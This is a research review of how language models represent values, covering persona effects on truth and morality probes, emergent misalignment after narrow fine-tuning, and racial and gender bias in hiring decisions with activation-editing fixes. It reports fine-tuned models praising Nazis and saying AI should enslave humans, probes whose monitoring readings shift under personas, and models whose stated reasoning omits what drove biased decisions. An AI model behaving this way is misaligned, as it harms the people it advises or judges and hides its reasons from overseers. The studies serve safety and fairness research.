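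The size of the changes depends on which tokens and layers one measures. The model prepares its reply at the last token of the prompt, so the activation there may partly represent what the persona is about to say about a word. When Kozlowski and colleagues instead averaged over all tokens after the system prompt, the pattern was nearly the same (r = 0.95), but the differences between the personas were about half as large. In the earliest layers, the relation between politics and evaluation was weak under every system prompt, and the opposite patterns appeared about halfway through the model.

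### Do personas resemble partisan text?

Most of the geometry stays the same under both personas; for example, "lawyer" remains close to "attorney". To isolate what changes, Kozlowski and colleagues subtracted the cosine under the conservative persona from the cosine under the liberal one for each of the 528 pairs of axes. They did this for eight models from four families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. On average, the differences in any two models correlated at 0.84.

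They also trained separate word2vec embeddings on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with about 69 million tokens for each side. The differences between these embeddings correlated with the differences between the personas at 0.64 on average. This connects the effect of a persona to how often words occur near each other in text, which shapes an embedding. Liberal and conservative writing differ in how often "liberal" occurs near "good", and a language model trained on both seems able to reproduce either side's associations on request.

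The match is only partial, since a correlation of 0.64 accounts for about 41% of the variation. Kozlowski and colleagues also chose the word2vec settings after comparing several, which may have made the match look better than it is.

The altered angles affect the model's answers. In the spillover test with these personas, each persona's own cosines gave the best predictions. Using the opposite persona's cosines lowered the correlation by 0.15 for the liberal persona and 0.17 for the conservative one, and using those from the assistant prompt lowered it by less. The spillover between two axes also tended to be larger under the persona that aligned them more closely (r = 0.69).

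### Readings of truth and morality under a persona

Developers can use probes to monitor whether a model represents a statement as true or an action as wrong. Kozlowski and colleagues trained such probes with an empty system prompt on two sets of uncontroversial examples. One set contained true and false statements based on Wikipedia articles, and the other acceptable and unacceptable actions, such as telling a supervisor truthfully or falsely that one is sick. They used ordinary linear probes, probes on eight sparse autoencoder features, and probes built from the vectors of words such as "accurate" and "unjust".

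On new uncontroversial items, the probes were 94–99% accurate for truth and about 99% accurate for morality. Accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that one truth probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

The results were very different for contested statements and actions. Without a persona, the linear probe assigned a median 86% probability of being true to claims that liberals tend to endorse. This rose to 98% under the liberal persona and fell well below 50% under the conservative one. For actions that conservatives tend to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3–21% under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe.

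The probes' weights are fixed, so the statements' representations must have moved relative to them. The result is therefore compatible with movement along a stable truth direction, and the high accuracy on ordinary statements suggests that the direction stayed largely in place. It is less clear whether the model represents an election-fraud claim as true under the conservative persona or represents that a conservative character would call the claim true. In either case, a monitor that relies on the probe would give a different reading for the same statement.

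The empty prompt isn't politically neutral either. With no persona, the probes classified most contested liberal stances as true or acceptable, and the model's own answers leaned the same way, even though the directions for "liberal" and "good" were nearly at right angles. A cosine near zero between a political label and "good" therefore doesn't rule out a slant on particular issues.

A persona can also develop without an explicit instruction. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The representation of general knowledge unrelated to the conversation mostly stayed the same. Steering along the same direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation. The paper suggests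 that the model takes on a role that the conversation cues.

### Values from a prompt and values from training

Many studies find a value direction by telling a model to hold the value. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared such directions with the directions for values a model expresses by default. They used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, power and tradition, and 26,334 questions people had asked chatbots.

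Han and colleagues had a model answer the same questions with an empty system prompt and with a prompt to prioritise a given value. Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed that value. The mean difference between the two groups, taken separately for each prompt condition, gave a default direction and a prompted direction for every value.

The two directions for the same value overlapped, and steering along either one made Qwen2.5 7B express the value more. To measure each direction's separate effect, Han and colleagues removed the part of each that pointed along the other. The table shows how much steering then changed the model's scores in English, averaged over the ten values.

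| Direction | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Default, without the overlap | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.31 | +0.52 |

In the questionnaire, the prompted direction kept more than half of its effect, while the default direction lost almost all of its own. In free-form answers, both kept about half. The prompted direction's apparent advantage may therefore have more to do with answering questionnaires than with values.

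Han and colleagues found a possible reason when they subtracted the default direction from the prompted one for each of the ten values. The differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. If each difference is the sum of a common part k and a part e of its own, all at right angles to each other, the cosine between any two is |k|² / (|k|² + |e|²), so the common part accounts for nearly half of the squared length. Steering along the common direction also made the model follow unrelated instructions about grammatical gender in translations. Prompting for a value thus seems to add a general tendency to follow the prompt.

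The prompted directions also favour more obvious words. For the value of achievement, steering along the prompted direction often produced "achievement", "growth" and "goals", while the default direction produced "work", "project" and "high". A researcher who uses a prompted direction to look for a bias may partly measure instruction-following and word choice, and may miss how the value appears in answers to people who never mentioned it.

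### How the wording of a question shifts the answer

A user doesn't need to specify a persona or a value to influence a model. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, studied questions that presuppose an answer, such as one asking which health risks of the flavour enhancer MSG science has proven. They describe a model's answer z to a prompt x as a mixture over latent concepts θ, which are unobserved factors such as how the model interprets the question:

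P(z | x) = ∫ P(z | x, θ) P(θ | x) dθ

The wording of a question changes P(θ | x), the weight of each concept. Suppose there are only two concepts. One treats MSG as a health risk and leads to the answer "harmful" 90% of the time, and the other treats the risk as a myth and leads to "harmful" 10% of the time. If a neutral question gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the probability of "harmful" is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If a leading question swaps the weights, the probability rises to 0.66, so the more likely answer changes even though the model has the same knowledge available.

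Kim and Torr rewrote the questions in three benchmarks with a positive or a negative slant. TruthfulQA has open-ended questions about common misconceptions, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and benchmark | Original | Positive slant | Negative slant | Correct in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA | 64.2 | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.9 |
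| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 48.8 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 61.9 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BoolQ | 65.7 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 62.8 |

Average accuracy doesn't show most of the effect of wording on TruthfulQA. Llama's accuracy ranged only from 43% to 52% across the three versions, but it answered just 4.4% of the questions correctly in all three, compared with the roughly 11% we would expect if success in each version were independent. The questions it got right in one wording therefore tended to be ones it got wrong in another. On BoolQ the wording made little difference, perhaps because a yes-or-no format gives the model less room to go along with a presupposition.

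The latent concepts in this account are an interpretation of the results, and Kim and Torr did not measure the concepts' weights. They steered Llama along a direction for the slant of a question, at seven strengths from −3 to 3. No single strength worked well for all questions, though for roughly 70% of them at least one strength gave the right answer. With seven attempts per question, some of those successes are probably luck, but the result suggests that the same kind of slant has a larger effect on some questions than on others.

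### Do value directions carry over between languages?

The same question asked in another language could also reach a different part of the concept space. In *Exploring Multilingual Human Value Concepts in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) looked for directions representing seven concepts, including fairness, morality and harmfulness, in 16 languages. They machine-translated pairs of contrasting English texts and computed a mean-difference direction for each concept in each language. They then measured the cosine similarity between the directions and tested whether a direction from one language could separate the contrasting texts in another.

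The results depended on the mix of languages in the pretraining text. In Llama 2, whose text was about 90% English, the directions for English differed from those for the other languages, which resembled each other. In BLOOMZ, which learned from a more balanced mix, the outliers were the four languages with the least text: Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa. Directions from English worked well on other languages in Llama 2, but directions from other languages worked well on English less often. In BLOOMZ, transfer mostly worked both ways.

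Xu and colleagues worry that one-way transfer could impose the values of a dominant language on others. A simpler explanation for part of this one-way transfer may be that a model trained mostly on English can represent the English examples more precisely. The English direction would then contain less noise and separate the pairs better in any language.

Value directions also transfer substantially across languages in newer models. When Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B with default value directions from English, questionnaire scores rose by 1.86 points in English, 2.13 in Spanish, 2.05 in French, 1.37 in Chinese and 1.29 in Korean.

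Neither study shows that a model has the same values in every language. A shared direction for "fair" means the model uses a similar scale across languages, but it could still place the same policy differently on that scale in Korean than in English. The test items also can't reveal a concept of fairness that differs from the English one, because they were all translated from English.

### Narrow training with broad effects

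Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. It changes the model's weights, so its effects persist across conversations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful advice, praise Nazi ideology and say that AI should enslave humans. When training on a narrow task causes misaligned behavior well outside that task, it is called emergent misalignment.

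The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with none before fine-tuning. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the original experiments found 6% on a broader set of 48 questions.

Insecure code alone doesn't cause the effect. The same code did not lead to similar misalignment when the users in the training examples asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Training on number sequences was enough to cause the effect when the sequences came from a model instructed to be evil. The training data left out those instructions, but the numbers often included ones with bad associations, such as 666. The effect was strongest when the test questions had a similar format to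 the training data. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, so it does not require earlier training on human preferences.

Several studies trace the effect to directions in the concept space. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, report that Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar directions for misalignment in separately fine-tuned models and could use a direction from one model to suppress the behaviour in another. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and colleagues explain this by arguing that a generally misaligned model is a more stable solution in training, and fits the training data better, than one that misbehaves only on the narrow task.

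Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the question using persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Betley and colleagues report that adding or subtracting these vectors, during fine-tuning or afterward, changed how misaligned the model became. Persona vectors also overlap with value directions. Han and colleagues found that their benevolence directions were closer to the persona vectors for altruism and forgiveness than their power directions were.

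Nadaf tested whether the relevant directions exist before fine-tuning. He ran the same responses through Qwen2.5 14B twice, after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one describing the same speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four topics, and these subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

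Removing this structure from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace had almost no effect. Adding it to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Moving activations along directions the model already has can therefore be enough to cause broad misalignment, even if those directions don't rotate at the point of intervention.

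This evidence has two weaknesses. The model without the subspace also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, so the intervention may have removed its ability to represent a bad adviser at all. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so other mechanisms may also contribute. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a more selective result. Deleting weights identified from one harmful topic often reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on another, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

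Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5 3B, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on recommendations for extreme sports. They then looked for components that contributed to misalignment in all three. They ranked attention heads by how far each moved activations toward misalignment, and three heads were in the top five for every copy. Restoring the original output of the top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical copy, from 51% to 13% in the financial one and from 42% to 11% in the sports one. They tested this on only nine prompts.

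*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes the idea of a general direction, finding none that transfers between different misaligned models. It also argues that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona. Instead, the closer a question was to the training data in the original model's space, the more harmful the answer was after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This agrees with the finding that the format of the question matters.

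How close a question is to the training data could determine how strongly fine-tuning affects it, while a common direction could determine what the effect is. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers some support for this, finding that fine-tuning moves the activations for training questions and test questions in similar directions. But this wouldn't explain why some studies find directions that transfer between models and another does not. Haseeb and Tahir and Nadaf each compared versions of a single original model, so their results can't show that the same direction would work in a different original model.

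### Could entangled values explain emergent misalignment?

Cho and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning alters or reverses one or more ordinary value directions, rather than a special direction for misalignment, and that the change spreads because the value directions overlap. They have not tested this explanation but plan to.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) gave misaligned models a questionnaire on moral concerns such as care. The answers of models fine-tuned on trivia moved toward the opposite pole from those of the original models, as we would expect if training had reversed a moral direction. The effect was weaker and less consistent in models fine-tuned on code. But a model playing an evil character would probably answer similarly, so the questionnaire can't show whether training reversed a moral direction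 or the model is playing a character.

The control with legitimate requests for insecure code is harder to explain with a simple version of the hypothesis. The code was equally flawed, so an overlap between "bad code" and "morally bad" should have caused misalignment there too. The hypothesis fits this result better if training acts on the wrongness of giving people flawed code without telling them. But then the change spreads from one moral wrong to others, and may have little to do with the overlap between moral value and other kinds of value, such as grammar or price.

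Results for closed models are another reason for doubt. Cho and colleagues did not see entangled ratings in large closed models, yet fine-tuning on insecure code made two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, broadly misaligned. This evidence is weak because ratings may not reveal all the entanglement inside a model.

A better test would measure entanglement in many models of similar ability, fine-tune them all on the same harmful data, and check whether the more entangled ones become more broadly misaligned. Researchers could also ask the fine-tuned models to rate grammar and prices again. If training has reversed a moral direction that influences price ratings, a watch in a cruel scene should now get a higher price rating than the same watch in a kind one. There would be little reason to expect this if training had changed the model's persona instead. The most direct test would reduce the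 overlap between value directions before fine-tuning. If the misalignment then spread just as widely, the overlap could not be its main cause.

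## What happens in hiring and admissions decisions?

Hiring is the best-studied case in which a direction in a model's concept space changes what happens to a person. The model answers yes or no, so researchers can edit its activations and count the decisions that change. They can also check whether the same résumé gets the same answer under different names, although equal acceptance rates may not always be the right aim. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, traced how representations affect hiring decisions more completely than anyone else so far.

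### The same résumé under different names

Karvonen and Marks varied the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from IT workers to signal a Black or White and a male or female candidate. For example, the same résumé might carry the name Tamika Williams (she/her) or Todd Baker (he/him). The model decided whether to interview the candidate, and the researchers measured bias as the difference between two groups' interview rates. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement about fairness. The figures here are averages over the four instructions unless stated otherwise.

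With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero, as in earlier studies. The researchers then added details that a real recruiter would have, such as the employer (Meta), the possible locations, and the description of company culture on Meta's careers page. The racial gap rose to 11.6 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B and 10.3 in Gemma 3 12B. It was between 6 and 9 points in three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4).

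All the substantial gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page was responsible, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it. The gaps also favoured the same groups when they used descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

The form of the answer also affected the racial gap. When the models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before deciding, the gap with Meta's details shrank to 0.1 points in Gemini and 3.9 points in GPT-4o. When the prompt also included an instruction to accept only about the top 10% of candidates, the gap grew to 7.4 points in Gemini and 4.6 points in GPT-4o. Testing only one version of the prompt could therefore have given a misleading picture of Gemini's bias.

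A strict cut-off also makes a given gap more serious in relative terms, as the bell-curve example showed. Under one of the four instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White ones. This gap of 6.3 points is smaller than Claude Sonnet 4's largest, where the rates were 64.2% and 52.9%, but Black candidates were twice as likely to get an interview. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) explains that under American regulators' four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the majority group's is initial evidence of adverse impact. If we apply the same ratio whichever group is ahead, Claude would pass at 82% and GPT-4o would fail at 50%.

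### When the résumé has no name

Employers often remove names from résumés to prevent discrimination. To test whether other details would still reveal race, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added one line to each résumé saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of broadly similar standing from the same two cities.

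That line alone produced a gap of 7.6 points in favour of the historically Black colleges in both Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 12B. Colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus, so the gap may not be due entirely to race. The best evidence that race was involved is that most of the gap disappeared under the correction described below, which the researchers built from explicit signals of race and gender in other texts.

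### What the models wrote about their decisions

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, in conditions where interview rates differed significantly. They found no mention of race or gender as a reason, so an employer would probably not catch the bias by reading the reasoning.

They then looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4 in its longer reasoning mode. The prompt said that over 200 people had applied and only 20 could get interviews. Claude's interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates, and its decision on 63 résumés flipped when the demographic signal changed. The reasoning didn't mention race or gender in any of these cases.

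One résumé described about 20 years of IT work in the military. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, Claude called the candidate's skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, Claude cited the outdated format and the lack of experience at modern technology companies, and recommended rejection. Both answers listed mostly the same strengths and weaknesses. The applicant was apparently close to the threshold for an interview, where either decision is easy to justify.

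Some of the 63 flips may not have been caused by the names, since long reasoning can vary between runs. But random changes would not consistently favour the same groups. In an exploratory analysis, demographic features also appeared in the activations about 70% of the way through the layers when models reasoned before answering, which suggests that models can process this information without writing about it. Karvonen and Marks caution that they examined few models and could have picked out patterns by chance.

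### Moving race and gender to a neutral value

Their correction changes the activations instead of the prompt. They first ran each model on a separate set of short, AI-written scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, and averaged the activations for each group. If r₊ is the average for one group and r₋ the average for the other, the unscaled direction is

d = (r₊ − r₋) / σ

The formula divides each number in the difference by σ, the standard deviation of that number across activations. This gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot for other reasons. Scaling d to length one gives the direction u. The neutral value b is halfway between the two groups' projections:

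b = (r₊·u + r₋·u) / 2

While the model runs, the correction moves every activation x to that value:

x → x − (x·u − b)u

This is affine concept editing. Karvonen and Marks applied it to race and gender together, at every layer and every token.

For example, suppose the group averages are (6, 5) and (0, 1), and the standard deviations are 2 and 1. The difference is (6, 4), the rescaled difference is (3, 4), and u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages have projections of 7.6 and 0.8, so b is 4.2. Suppose a résumé has the activation (5, 6) under one name and (−1, 2) under another.

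| | Activation | Projection on u | Edited activation | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | (5, 6) | 7.8 | (2.84, 3.12) | 4.2 |
| Second name | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | (0.92, 4.56) | 4.2 |

A decision that depends on the activation only through u will now be the same for both names. But the edited activations still differ by (1.92, −1.44), which is a third of the original difference. The rescaling turned u away from the line between the group averages, so moving along u can't make the two activations identical. A later layer could in principle use the remaining difference.

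Ordinary ablation would also give both names the same projection, by setting it to zero. In preliminary tests, this worked in Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers. Zero may be far from the model's normal projections. If the two groups had average projections of 100 and 104, moving them to the midpoint would shift each by 2, but moving them to zero would shift them by 100 and 104. Gemma 3 has unusually long activation vectors, which Karvonen and Marks suggest may be why it was so sensitive.

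### How well the correction worked

The table shows the racial gap in percentage points, where positive numbers favour Black candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Simple prompt | Meta's details | Meta's details, corrected | College clue | College clue, corrected | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
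| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 | −0.1 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. These figures are averages, and individual instructions could leave larger gaps. With one instruction, the corrected Gemma 3 12B still selected women for interviews 5.4 points more often than men. With another, it selected candidates from the predominantly White colleges 4.5 points more often than those from the historically Black ones, so the correction had reversed the bias. With so few résumés, some of these gaps could be due to chance.

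The correction also changed how many people got interviews. With Meta's details, Mistral had accepted 34% of White candidates and 46% of Black candidates. Afterward it accepted about 33% of each, so nearly all of the change came from accepting fewer Black candidates. Gemma 3 12B went from accepting 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates to accepting 67% of both. Setting race and gender to a neutral value therefore equalizes the acceptance rates without controlling how high they are. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to adjust the threshold again.

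### A race representation that depends on the task

The direction found in short, artificial scenarios also worked on full résumés, which suggests that these models represent race similarly in different settings. Nguyen and Tan (2025) reached a different conclusion in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They studied two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which decided whether to admit university applicants or hire job applicants. Each profile contained a name and a few qualifications, such as grades and the number of recommendation letters.

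Gemma favoured White over Black applicants, the opposite of what Karvonen and Marks found. It admitted 62% of applicants with White names, 58% with Asian names, 52% with Latino names and 50% with Black names. Llama did favour Black over White applicants. It hired 83% of applicants with Asian names, 79% with Latino names, 66% with Black names and 50% with White names.

Nguyen and Tan tested every profile four times, using a name from a different one of the four groups each time, and took the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Their bias score is 100 times the average of this standard deviation across profiles. A profile contributes 0 if all four decisions agree, about 43 if one differs and 50 if they split evenly. A score of 7.28 therefore means that the decision depended on the name for about 15 to 17% of profiles. But a model that rejects everyone also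 scores 0, so a low score is a good sign only if the acceptance rate stays reasonable.

Instructions not to discriminate did not solve the problem. One raised Gemma's bias score in hiring from 8.55 to 20.34, and several others made the model reject everyone.

Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search to find where the models represented race. This method copies part of one applicant's activation into another's and adjusts which part it copies until the decision changes as it would if the names had been swapped. In Gemma, a 500-dimensional subspace of the 2,048-dimensional activation gave the best results. Replacing each applicant's values in this subspace with the average over all races cut the bias score in admissions from 13.54 to 5.75. Doing the same with a subspace found for hiring cut the score there from 8.55 to 5.31.

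Here too, setting the race subspace to an average value was safer than setting it to zero. Zeroing it worked in admissions but made Gemma reject everyone in hiring. Zeroing a random subspace of the same size made Gemma reject everyone in both tasks, which suggests that the damage came from the size of the edit rather than the loss of information about race.

Nguyen and Tan then tested the admissions subspace in other settings. In hiring, averaging cut Gemma's bias score from 7.28 to 2.67 and raised the acceptance rate by only about 4 points. But removing a random subspace at the same layer also lowered the score, to 3.95, so nearly three quarters of the improvement could have come from disturbing the activations in any way, rather than from the admissions subspace transferring to hiring.

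Changing the format caused more problems. When the admissions profile was a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the score fell from 9.50 to 3.11, but only because Gemma rejected nearly everyone. The acceptance rate for applicants with White names dropped from 44% to 4%. Transfer from lists to paragraphs worked better.

Stating the applicant's race also changed the bias. Gemma had admitted applicants with White names most often, but it admitted only 19% of applicants whose profiles stated that they were White, a far lower rate than for any other group. Intervening on the admissions subspace reduced this bias, but no better than replacing the whole activation with an average.

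Llama showed little useful transfer. The admissions subspace lowered the hiring score from 27.70 to 0, but the model then accepted every applicant.

### Why did one correction transfer better?

Model size is one possible reason. Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, and larger models may have a more general representation of race. But the studies also looked for race in different ways, which could matter as much.

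Distributed alignment search chooses a subspace by its effect on one decision. At the last token, where Nguyen and Tan made their edits, the activation already contains much of the model's preparation for its answer. The subspace may therefore represent how race affects an admissions decision in a certain format more than it represents race itself. Karvonen and Marks used differences between group averages, which don't depend on the model's answers. They computed these from scenarios about many kinds of decisions, which should average out features of any single task.

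The edits also differed. Karvonen and Marks changed one direction for race and one for gender at every layer and token, including the name, while Nguyen and Tan changed hundreds of dimensions at one token in one layer. Nguyen and Tan's edit came after other parts of the model had already used the name, and it could have disturbed more of the information about the applicant's qualifications.

Running both methods on the same models would distinguish between these explanations. If the mean-difference direction also failed in Gemma 2B when the format changed, the model's size or generation would be the more likely cause.

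### Do newer models still favour one group?

Several studies from 2026 tested more models, though most measured only their outputs. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. No later model significantly favoured White names, and most favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

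This is not enough to conclude that the problem is going away. The prompts listed the firm, job title and location, but didn't describe the company's culture or limit the number of interviews. Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias with simple prompts, but the same models showed gaps of 6 to 12 points when the prompts were more realistic. The change since 2023 is also measured against only one older model.

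*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the preference for women extends to Japan, where women hold only about 11% of management positions. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Women's names raised the overall score by 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no significant difference.

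Replacing the names with a placeholder removed nearly all of the effect, which was almost inevitable because the prompts for men and women were then identical. It also caused GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests. The résumés were American ones that Claude had converted to the Japanese format, so the study is a better test of the language and format than of how models judge Japanese careers.

Real résumés can contain clues to ethnicity and gender even without names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés in Singapore. Languages helped the models infer ethnicity, and hobbies helped them infer gender. The models favoured résumés that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men over those that suggested Malay or Indian women, so the preference for women and minorities in the American tests isn't universal. Asking the models for their reasons did not reliably reduce the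 bias and may have made it worse in some models.

### The job advert and the salary

The wording of a job advert can also change how a model treats candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi had six small open models rate how well jobs suited candidates with identical qualifications. Women's average rating was 6.72 out of 10 for adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 7.53 for adverts with words such as "collaborative". The difference for men was smaller and not significant.

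Adverts that asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered Black candidates' average rating from 8.45 to 6.25, compared with adverts that stressed equal opportunity. White candidates' average fell only from 7.16 to 6.16, but it was the lowest of any group under both kinds of advert. The exclusionary wording therefore mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive wording had given other candidates, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe it as a penalty for candidates who aren't White. They also found that the competitive adverts were closer to male words in two embedding models. Neither of these models rated the candidates, so this is only indirect evidence about what happened inside the models that did.

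Models can favour one group in hiring and another in pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), which covers older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, found that women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, but that most of the models offered women less money. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pay gap with 2,484 résumés and five models. Every model's average salary estimate was 1 to 3% higher for the male version of a résumé.

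Part of this second gap came from the adjectives in the résumés, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When Keita and colleagues made the wording identical except for the name, title and pronouns, some models still gave men higher estimates. Where they could detect this remaining gap, it was roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap.

The hiring and pay results are geometrically consistent because the two answers depend on different weights, and the same gender direction can have a positive cosine with one set and a negative cosine with the other. Subtracting points from women's hiring scores would therefore not correct the bias in pay. Moving gender to a neutral value could in principle correct both, but none of these studies tested it.

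### Inside the models in 2026

Two of the 2026 studies did examine activations during hiring decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built a direction for expertise from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and their opposites. They then steered three models along it while the models judged 111 résumés for an IT job.

| Model | Hired when steered toward novice | Hired without steering | Hired when steered toward expert |
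|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

This suggests one way an applicant's group could affect a decision. If a name moves the activation along the expertise direction, it can change the chance of being hired even though the qualifications are the same. In a separate test with questions about people's jobs, stating the user's race, gender or income shifted the projection on this direction. The differences by race and gender mostly did not appear in the reading level of the models' answers. The paper is inconsistent about these differences. Its text describes differences by race, but a caption reports no significant differences by race or gender.

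Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, examined where the preferences come from. Across 177 occupations, instruction-tuned models chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. They compared ten base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the penalty for disability about two and a half times as large.

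These increases look large because the base models hardly responded to anything in the profiles. Post-training also made the weights on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to those weights, the advantage for women grew by 10% to 50%, while the penalty for disability shrank. Most of the change may therefore come from the models responding more strongly to profiles in general.

That doesn't explain why disability has the opposite sign from the other two. Wang and colleagues measured how much each group label contributed to the hiring decision at every layer of Olmo 3 32B, before and after post-training. The contribution changed little in the early layers. By the last layer, it was more favourable for women (by 0.27) and Black candidates (by 0.44), and slightly less favourable for disabled candidates (by 0.08). Averaged over all layers, disability also had the least favourable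 change in Olmo 3 7B and Qwen2.5 72B.

Olmo's training data is public, so Wang and colleagues could look for a cause there. In the safety part of the data, examples that advocate equal standing were 34% rarer for disabled people than for women and 40% rarer than for Black people. This fits the pattern in the activations, but with only three groups, the match could be a coincidence. Training copies of the model with more such examples about disability would show whether the examples change its decisions.

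## How are these biases measured, and do the measurements predict decisions?

In hiring, researchers can measure bias by counting decisions. Developers often want to find a bias before anyone relies on a model, so they measure its concept space. These measurements are useful warnings only if biases in the concept space also appear in decisions, and studies that compared the two have produced different results.

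### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the best-known measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). A later version appeared in *Science* in 2017. WEAT adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words into categories. People sort faster when flowers, rather than insects, are paired with pleasant words. WEAT replaces sorting speed with the cosine similarity between word embeddings.

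The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a target word w is

s(w) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size is

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

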